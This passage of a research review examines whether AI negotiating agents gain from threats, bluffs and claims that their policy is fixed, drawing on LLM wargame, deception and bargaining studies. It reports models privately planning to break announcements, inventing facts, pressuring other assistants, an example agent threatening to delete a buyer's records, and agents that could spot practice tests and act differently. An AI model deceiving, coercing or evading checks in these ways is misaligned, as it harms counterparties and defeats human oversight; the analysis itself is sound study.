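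Payne gave the leaders personalities. Premier Beta, who ran one of the two countries, was "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic", and the briefing for the other side described him as erratic and dangerously tolerant of risk. A model that played Beta and called itself unpredictable may simply have been following its instructions. Claude, for example, wrote while playing Beta against a copy of itself that its reputation for unpredictability would keep the other side guessing.

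Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. Three models with the same script behaved very differently, which is good evidence that the script doesn't explain everything. But this doesn't show how Gemini would have behaved without the script, and opponents who had read that Beta was erratic didn't have to infer that from his conduct.

Gemini looks much less reckless in a different test. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned risks from AI into short stories with the payoffs of well-known games, including 379 versions of chicken. Models chose for the people in the stories and were not told to play an erratic leader. In the chicken stories, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each chose the action with the best total payoff for the two sides 91% of the time.

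In stories based on the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, Gemini chose the action that was best for both sides only 18% of the time. So its caution in chicken seems to have come from how bad a crash is for the driver. The models made single decisions and had no reputation to build, but the results suggest that Gemini's wild behavior in Payne's games was due in good part to the setting.

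The three models Payne tested are also out of date. Newer models might play the same game quite differently, and Payne recommends larger tournaments that track how behaviour changes across generations.

### A factory that acted like a madman by accident

*Sharing is caring* (Wang, Wang and Sobey, 2026) also uses the madman label, but for agents that learn by trial and error and don't use language. Wang and colleagues simulated a factory that supplies a retailer. The factory could report its true stock, report a false number or say nothing. When it was free to mix these, it never settled on one. When demand was high, it reported its true stock 19% of the time, gave a false number 41% of the time and otherwise said nothing. Wang and colleagues compare this to the madman strategy.

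The comparison is weak. The factory made no threats or demands, so the retailer had nothing to concede. The inconsistency didn't help the factory either. It scored 1,672 with the mixture and 1,711 when it always lied, while the retailer did better under the mixture than under any other arrangement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the factory had failed to find its best strategy. The result is better evidence that learning agents can get stuck on a suboptimal strategy than that they can learn to benefit from seeming mad.

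### Announcing one thing and doing another

Payne's models could signal one thing while planning another, but his design makes it hard to tell a planned deception from a change of mind. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *When Agents Lie*. They had a group of five agents play ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then chose an action. The announcements were not binding and had no direct effect on payoffs.

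GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick played six games. How often a model went against its announcements depended heavily on the game. When all five agents used the same model, Claude never did so in one game but went against 62% of its announcements in another. Llama's rate ranged from 10% to 98.6%.

In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the models had already planned the deception privately in more than 90% of cases. The exception was GPT-5.2 in a game where one player has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. It had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements there and seems mostly to have reacted to what the others said.

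"Planned" here refers to a written plan, which Shi and colleagues point out may not reflect what goes on inside a model. The design may also have raised the figure, because the agent had to state separately what it would do and what it would say, and then saw the plan again just before it acted. The researchers warn against using their rates to estimate how often agents lie in real use.

An earlier paper from the same project, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), assigned the announcements to the models instead of letting them choose. That design can show whether a model will break a promise, but not whether it made the promise intending to break it.

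### When one model takes another at its word

The most damaging misunderstandings arose in the Diner's Dilemma, in which five people each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. The payoffs that Shi and colleagues report imply the following scores.

| Orders | Score for a cheap meal | Score for an expensive meal |
|---|---|---|
| All cheap | 3.0 | – |
| One expensive, four cheap | 1.8 | 6.8 |
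| Four expensive, one cheap | −1.8 | 3.2 |
| All expensive | – | 2.0 |

Whatever the others order, a diner gains 3.8 by choosing the expensive meal. If everyone does so, they all get 2 instead of 3.

A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 a round on average, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while they earned 2.62. Llama behaved as if announcements were commitments, so when the others said they would order the cheap meal, it tended to order that meal. GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as non-binding and ordered the expensive meal. The earnings gap appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten.

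Llama didn't always act as if the announcements were true, though. If the others always ordered the expensive meal, these averages mean that Llama chose the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. That was enough to lose Llama most of its earnings. It did even worse when it announced last, because it had more false announcements to respond to.

GPT-5.2 and Claude came to trust each other more. In the first round about 90% of their announcements were false, as they promised cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing expensive meals, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale. But they still earned exactly 2 each. Honestly announcing selfish behaviour gained them nothing, because the other diners' best reply was an expensive meal whatever they heard. In chicken, such an announcement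 would have helped a driver if the other driver believed it.

An agent that doesn't do what it announced may also have been making an empty threat. When all five diners were Llama agents, they nearly always announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, and they earned almost 3 each. A listener who assumed that agents only break their word to do something worse would have misjudged them.

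### Free messages can make play steadier

Announcements may still influence the agent that makes them. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small language models play ten rounds of four simple games. In half the matches, each model sent a one-sentence message before every round. Sending a message carried no penalty, and the models could ignore the messages.

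The models switched actions from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Lorè and colleagues made 96 comparisons across models, games and the stories used to present the games. Messages clearly made play steadier in 71 comparisons and less steady in five, all of which used social or team stories.

Much of this improvement came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which had been alternating almost mechanically. Their switching rates fell by 83 and 74 percentage points, compared with 15 and 8 for Gemma and Falcon. The average therefore overstates how much messages would help a model that already plays sensibly.

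One of the four games, Snowdrift, ranks its outcomes in the same order as chicken. Messages made mutual cooperation, which in chicken means that both drivers swerve, at least 25 percentage points more common, and average scores rose too. The models could have used their messages to say that they would never swerve. Talking helped these models avoid a crash, but there is no sign that it helped one of them bully the other.

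A model can also be steady without keeping its commitments. Lorè and colleagues measured whether a model repeated its last action, not whether it did what its message had said or held its course when doing so left it worse off. GPT-5.2 was perfectly steady in the Diner's Dilemma while going against almost every announcement it made to copies of itself.

### Pressure in a negotiation

Threats between language models can work when the target has something to lose. In one experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), two AI assistants had to agree on a meeting time for their users, who preferred different slots. The researchers told one assistant to pressure the other and gave it ways to penalize the other, so it could carry out its threats.

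The threatening assistant got the meeting slot it wanted in 53.5% of negotiations, compared with 2.7% when both sides negotiated normally. But 44.7% of the negotiations ended with no meeting, mostly when the other assistant was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the threatening assistant turned down. These negotiations had a limit of 8 turns instead of the usual 12, so some might have succeeded with more turns.

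Failures to schedule a meeting cancelled out most of the threatening assistant's gains. Smith and colleagues scored the preferred slot as 1, an acceptable one as 0.5 and no meeting as 0. The assistant averaged about 0.54, barely above the 0.5 it would have scored by taking an acceptable slot every time. Abreu and Gul's obstinate bargainers waste value in the same way.

Threats can do more damage in a larger group. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) had four agents share a limited resource, such as a lake of fish, and made one uncooperative. Threats were one of six kinds of bad behaviour they tried. With most models, a single uncooperative agent could exhaust the resource within a few rounds. The researchers mainly measured how long the resource lasted, not whether the other agents gave up their share to the one that threatened them.

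### The claim that nobody has tested

None of these experiments tests what happens when an agent claims that its policy, the rule that determines what it does, cannot change. Payne's leaders chose again every turn, and everyone knew they would. The announcements in the other games were only about the next move. The assistant that demanded a meeting slot could make others worse off, but it didn't have to convince anyone that it couldn't accept a different time.

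The nearest design is in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests AI assistants that bargain for their users. Some of the scripted opponents falsely claim that an offer is final. One kind gives way after two firm refusals. Another, which represents an institution, falsely says there is nobody to appeal to.

This is a useful test of whether an assistant can see through a bluff, but an assistant that never believed such claims would also do well against these opponents. To find out whether claiming to be unable to change position gives a speaker leverage, an experimenter would also need some agents that really can't change theirs, and would have to ensure that the listener loses something by refusing them. The listener would then face the same problem as the shopkeeper.

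## Whether an AI agent gains by saying its policy is fixed

Without a direct test, simple arithmetic can show how a sensible listener should respond when an AI agent claims its policy can't change. Experiments have tested some of the assumptions behind the arithmetic.

Suppose a supplier's AI agent is negotiating with a buyer over how to divide a joint gain of 100. The agent demands 80 and says its policy does not allow it to accept less. The buyer can take the remaining 20 or insist on 50. If she insists, the agent will give her the 50 unless its policy really is fixed, in which case it will refuse and both sides will get nothing.

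If the buyer thinks the agent is bound with probability b, insisting brings her 50(1 − b) on average. She should yield only if

20 > 50(1 − b)

which means that b must be above 60%. Ellsberg's critical risk gives the same answer. Yielding costs her 30 of the 50 she could otherwise have had, a failed deal costs her all 50, and 30/50 is 60%.

Suppose 30% of such agents are bound, and every agent claims to be. By the belief formula from the shop example, her belief that the agent is bound stays at 30%. Insisting is worth 35 to her on average, so she should refuse. An unbound agent gains nothing by making the claim, and a bound one loses the deal even though it told the truth.

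Now suppose she can run a check that every bound agent passes and that exposes 80% of false claims. Out of 100 agents, the 30 bound ones pass, and so do 14 of the 70 unbound ones. A claim that passes is therefore true with probability 30/44, or 68%, so she should yield.

| What the buyer has learned | Chance that the agent is bound | Average result of insisting on 50 | Result of taking 20 | Better choice |
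|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the agent makes the claim | 30% | 35 | 20 | Insist |
| The claim passed the check | 68% | 16 | 20 | Yield |
| The check exposed the claim | 0% | 50 | 20 | Insist |

A check that exposed less than about 71% of false claims would not change her decision.

The check raises the buyer's average result only from 35 to 36.8, because she now gives in to 14 bluffers as well as the 30 bound agents. A bound agent's result rises from 0 to 80, so the supplier has much more reason than the buyer to pay for a check, if its agent really is bound. Unbound agents also do slightly better, averaging 56 instead of 50, so they will keep bluffing if exposure carries no penalty.

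### When refusing could be catastrophic

If a bound agent can do great damage, even a much weaker belief that the agent is bound is enough to make the buyer yield. Suppose the agent also controls her business records and says it will delete them if she refuses, which would cost her a further 2,950. Yielding still costs her 30, but refusing a bound agent now costs 3,000, so her critical risk is 1%. If she trusts the agent to leave the records alone once she yields, she should give in without running any check.

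She might have to yield even to an agent that failed a check. Suppose the check wrongly marks 5% of bound agents as bluffers. Out of 100 agents, it would then mark 56 unbound ones and an average of 1.5 bound ones as bluffers. An agent that failed would still have a 2.6% chance of being bound, which is above 1%. Checks good enough for haggling may therefore be little use against a catastrophic threat.

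Schwartz and Horowitz presented British participants with an automated nuclear threat, which resembles an AI agent's claim that its policy is fixed more than it resembles haggling. But they told participants that the system was on, so their results don't show how people would respond to a claim with nothing to back it up.

### Free claims between language models

Language models already make similar claims. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) lists take-it-or-leave-it offers among the tactics models used in a trading game. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models, most often OpenAI's o4-mini, made up claims about the alternatives they would have if talks failed.

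*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) is the closest test of whether an AI agent gains from such claims. In the study, pairs of models haggled over groceries such as a kilogram of rice. Each side had a private limit, the worst price at which it would still gain from a deal. In some versions, one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own. Another model scored how honest the better-informed side was about its limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete helpfulness. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. They mostly misled or withheld information, though in one trial a seller falsely gave its minimum as about $1 above the real one.

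Agents that made misleading claims did not win better prices, even though their opponents were slightly more trusting than sceptical. The less-informed side, which knew only its own limit, got between 58% and 70% of the gains from trade. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the false claims weren't convincing enough to move the price, while the less-informed side opened with high demands and the other side drifted towards them.

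This result supports the view that listeners discount claims about limits when nothing backs them up, though not conclusively. The side that misled its opponent also knew the opponent's limit, and this knowledge may itself have led it to concede more. Also, none of the models was bound to its stated limit, so the experiment can't show what happens when some of the claims are true.

### What changes when the listener can check

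A second experiment, *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), varied how easily a listener could check what it was told. In a game called MixTalk, one model described a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another. The sender's goal was to make a good impression, and it could leave things out. The receiver had to estimate the true facts. It could check half of them, but only a few in each round and at a cost. If a check caught a lie, the sender received a penalty.

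Mahmud and colleagues then changed the rules for one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. The sender invented and exaggerated much more when its claims carried no penalty and could not be checked. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with this automatic disclosure and least accurate when claims were unchecked and unpenalised.

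The result matches the theory of cheap talk, though it comes from a single pair of models and a game without threats. It also suggests how an agent might mislead the buyer without lying. The agent could show her a real rule that forbids it to accept less than 80, without mentioning that the supplier can lift it with one command. A useful check would have to cover what the agent leaves out as well as what it says.

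An agent can also spend more on a check than the check is worth. In the smaller version of MixTalk, GPT-4.1 mini judged the facts about as accurately as GPT-5 mini, but it averaged −0.20 points to GPT-5 mini's 0.56. Nearly all of the gap came from what GPT-4.1 mini spent on checks. The buyer in the example gains only 1.8 from her check, so she shouldn't pay more than that for it.

### Reasons to believe a fixed-policy claim

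Software often can't depart from a fixed policy, whereas a person who says he can't change his mind is usually exaggerating. A vending machine has no way to negotiate its prices, and a firm can install a program that blocks any deal below a set value, even if its language model has agreed to it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) suggests, as an idea for further research, that firms may already be creating such commitments when they limit the number of bargaining rounds or require a profit check before a deal goes through.

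Even if nobody ever alters a language model, it can give different answers to different messages, and often to the same message on different occasions. Its policy could be completely fixed and still include giving way to a buyer who insists. A separate program that rejects any offer below 80 is therefore much better evidence of a firm minimum price than a promise that nobody will retrain the model.

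Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect people to want AI agents that can make credible commitments, because such commitments can make cooperation easier. For example, an AI system might commit to erasing private information, whereas a person can't forget on purpose. They warn that the same ability makes threats more credible. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, would work better if the attacker could prove that paying would restore the files. In the shopkeeper's rule, this proof lowers q.

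### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's code before choosing an action. The two programs form a "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Tennenholtz's example, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise betrays it. Two copies therefore cooperate. A player who switched to a program that betrays would gain nothing, because the other program would detect the difference and betray it in return.

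This program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two versions of it, one in C++ and one in Python, would not cooperate with each other. A sturdier program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two such programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) analyses another approach, in which a program runs its opponent to see what it does. This can work even when the opponent's code is hard to interpret.

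Most of this research is about cooperation, but readable code could also make a demand believable. If the buyer can see that the agent's code rejects anything below 80 and knows that nobody will change it, she should accept the remaining 20. But she could also submit a program that rejects anything below 50 for her, and a supplier who read it would do best to ask for 50. Both outcomes are stable, so readable code can make a commitment credible, but it doesn't determine which side's commitment prevails.

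Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read strategies from code. They gave models 239 short programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. If a check were 88% accurate for both bound and unbound agents, a claim that passed it would have a 76% chance of being true in the buyer's example, which is enough to make her yield.

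The programs in that test were much simpler than a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs to play against each other. Models told to deceive sometimes wrote code that seemed mainly designed to mislead the reader, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents by doing so. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mutual inspection of code had no practical applications yet.

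### Reasons to doubt a fixed-policy claim

The supplier may be able to replace what the buyer inspected. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists as one weakness of commitments based on code that someone may change the code after an inspection. The supplier could show the buyer an agent with a firm limit on Monday and edit its instructions on Tuesday. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, inspection adds nothing, and the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game.

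The supplier may not want to be inspected. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. A supplier's code could contain its customers' data or the lowest price it would really accept, and seeing that price would help the buyer more than proof of commitment would help the supplier.

If a principal can overrule its AI agent, even a strict rule binds only the agent. The buyer can ask to speak to a person, knowing that the supplier would rather have 50 than nothing. Hammond and colleagues observe that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand more decisions to AI agents. To make the agent's demand more believable, the supplier has to give up the chance to correct the agent's mistakes.

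People who can overrule an agent may not do so in time. Hammond and colleagues recall that an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to stop the system but trusted it. A buyer who needs a deal within minutes might reasonably treat an agent's policy as fixed even if the principal could overrule the agent the next day.

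### Testing copies of the agent

A buyer may be able to copy an AI agent and practise negotiating with the copies, which she can't do with a human. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to find out in advance what the other will do. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) assumes that an AI agent may be unable to tell a good enough simulation from reality.

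Suppose the buyer first practices on fresh copies of the agent, insisting on 50 each time, and an unbound agent would give way in 20% of these negotiations. One concession proves that the agent can accept less than 80. An unbound agent has only about a 26% chance of refusing six times in a row, so six straight refusals raise her belief that the agent is bound from 30% to 62%, just enough to make her yield. She could also try a different argument on each copy, then use whichever one worked when she negotiates for real. A bluffing agent is therefore in a weaker position than a bluffing person, who has to hold out only once.

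A buyer can learn an agent's policy from practice sessions only if the agent behaves the same way in the real negotiation. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing can deter opportunism only if the program can't tell tests from real situations. An agent that recognised the practice sessions could refuse every time, convincing the buyer that its policy was fixed, and then settle for 50 when the deal was real.

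### An honest agent can be wrong about itself

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent knows whether it is bound, but a language model may not. It may sincerely say that it will never accept less than 80 and then accept 50, because its statements about itself are often poor predictions of what it does.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran nine sets of tests on twelve versions of language models and asked the models to predict the results. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when someone pushed back, which is fairly close to giving way in a negotiation. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do so in any subject, but it sometimes did.

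Across all the tests, the correlation between what models predicted about themselves and what they did was only 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. Their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" matched their behaviour just as well, at 0.28, so the models seemed to have no special knowledge of themselves. The largest models were no better in this respect. Models also described themselves more favourably than they described AI agents in general.

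*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) separately compared models' self-ratings with their behaviour and found an inconsistent relationship, which was negative for several traits. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Training may therefore help models predict themselves, but Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record also changed its behaviour, so its predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training.

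An agent might also fail to notice that someone has changed it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that four models often confused direct changes to their internal activity with the effects of an unusual prompt. They concluded that there isn't enough evidence that language models monitor their own internal states. If they don't, a supplier could loosen its agent's limit, and the agent might go on describing the old one in good faith.

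Agents can be wrong about their circumstances too. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises an agent cannot keep, such as a reminder for tomorrow from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it. Four small models with no tools and no information about their own limits made such promises, or falsely claimed to have done the task already, in 45.9% of their replies. A leading model did so in 4.4%. Tang and colleagues note that developers rarely tell a model what will persist after its turn ends.

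An AI agent's threats, like its promises to users, can be empty because the agent can't carry them out. An agent that tells a buyer it will never deal with them again can't enforce this if it has no memory of past conversations, because the buyer can start a new one. Nor can an agent bind its principal just by saying that the principal won't negotiate.

The buyer should therefore give little weight to the agent's account of its own policy, even if she is sure it isn't lying. She would learn more from the supplier's records of past negotiations, especially if they included cases in which the agent refused 50 and lost the deal. The reverse happened in Payne's crisis games, where opponents learned to discount threats that GPT-5.2 didn't carry out.

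### The race to commit first

If buyers could reliably tell which agents were bound, suppliers would want bound agents, and soon buyers would too. Suppose both sides use agents to divide a gain of 100, and every bound agent demands 80. An unbound agent accepts 20 when it meets a bound one, two unbound agents get 50 each, and two bound agents get nothing.

| Share of agents that are bound | Average result for a bound agent | Average result for an unbound agent | Negotiations without a deal |
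|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 (the first one to commit) | 50 | 0% |
| 30% | 56 | 41 | 9% |
| 60% | 32 | 32 | 36% |
| 90% | 8 | 23 | 81% |

Principals gain by switching to bound agents until 60% of agents are bound. At that point, more than a third of negotiations fail, and everyone averages 32 instead of the 50 they would get if no agents were bound. Better ways to check whether an agent is bound could therefore leave both sides worse off by making it worthwhile to bind agents.

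Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes a more dangerous form of this contest. An agent that chooses purely by expected consequences gives in to a credible threat when it expects resisting to turn out worse, so whoever commits first can exploit whoever commits later. An agent counts as first if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully or learned much about the others.

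In his example, two very capable AI systems each resolve to punish bullies severely, wanting only to protect themselves. One defines bullying as demanding more than a certain formula for fair division allows, and the other uses a different formula. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments force them into war.

One objection is that systems this intelligent would see the danger and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early could make them decide before they were wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, while an AI system might do so by altering its own code, and that AI systems may be harder to retaliate against. He states these claims strongly but holds them weakly,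 and he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reply from April 2025, argued that an AI system could resist such pressure by committing before it simulated the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, though he still thought his proposal might stop a small conflict between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

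Commitment races between AI systems remain theoretical. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, who trained a small model to maximise its profit from haggling. When they trained only one side, it got better prices and became less honest. When they trained the same model to play both sides, it closed fewer deals, which in some versions lost up to 14% of the available gains. Those models could still change their positions, so the result shows that aggressive bargainers can fail to reach deals with each other, but not that they would lock themselves into a conflict.

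### What being believed can cost

A believable claim helps an agent little if the buyer can go elsewhere. Suppose another supplier would give her a deal worth 30. If she is certain that the agent will never accept less than 80, she leaves, and the agent gets nothing. If she thinks it may be bluffing, she has a reason to stay and ask for 50. An agent that convinces people it can't compromise may therefore lose customers to more flexible agents.

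If she can't leave, she has a reason to get rid of the agent. Suppose the agent that controls her records makes its demand in 100 negotiations. Yielding every time would cost her 3,000 in all, so she would gain by spending any smaller amount to remove its access safely. She could also complain to a regulator or to the agent's principal, who may be legally responsible for the damage. Hammond and colleagues recommend rules about which commitments AI agents may make and where, and they want humans to keep the power to intervene when the stakes are high.

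No one has tested how readily people would exclude or shut down such an agent. But an AI agent can often be switched off, which usually isn't possible with a person who claims to be beyond control. If the buyer believes that an agent will delete her records and that its owner can't restrain it, she has good reason to ask whoever runs its servers to switch it off.
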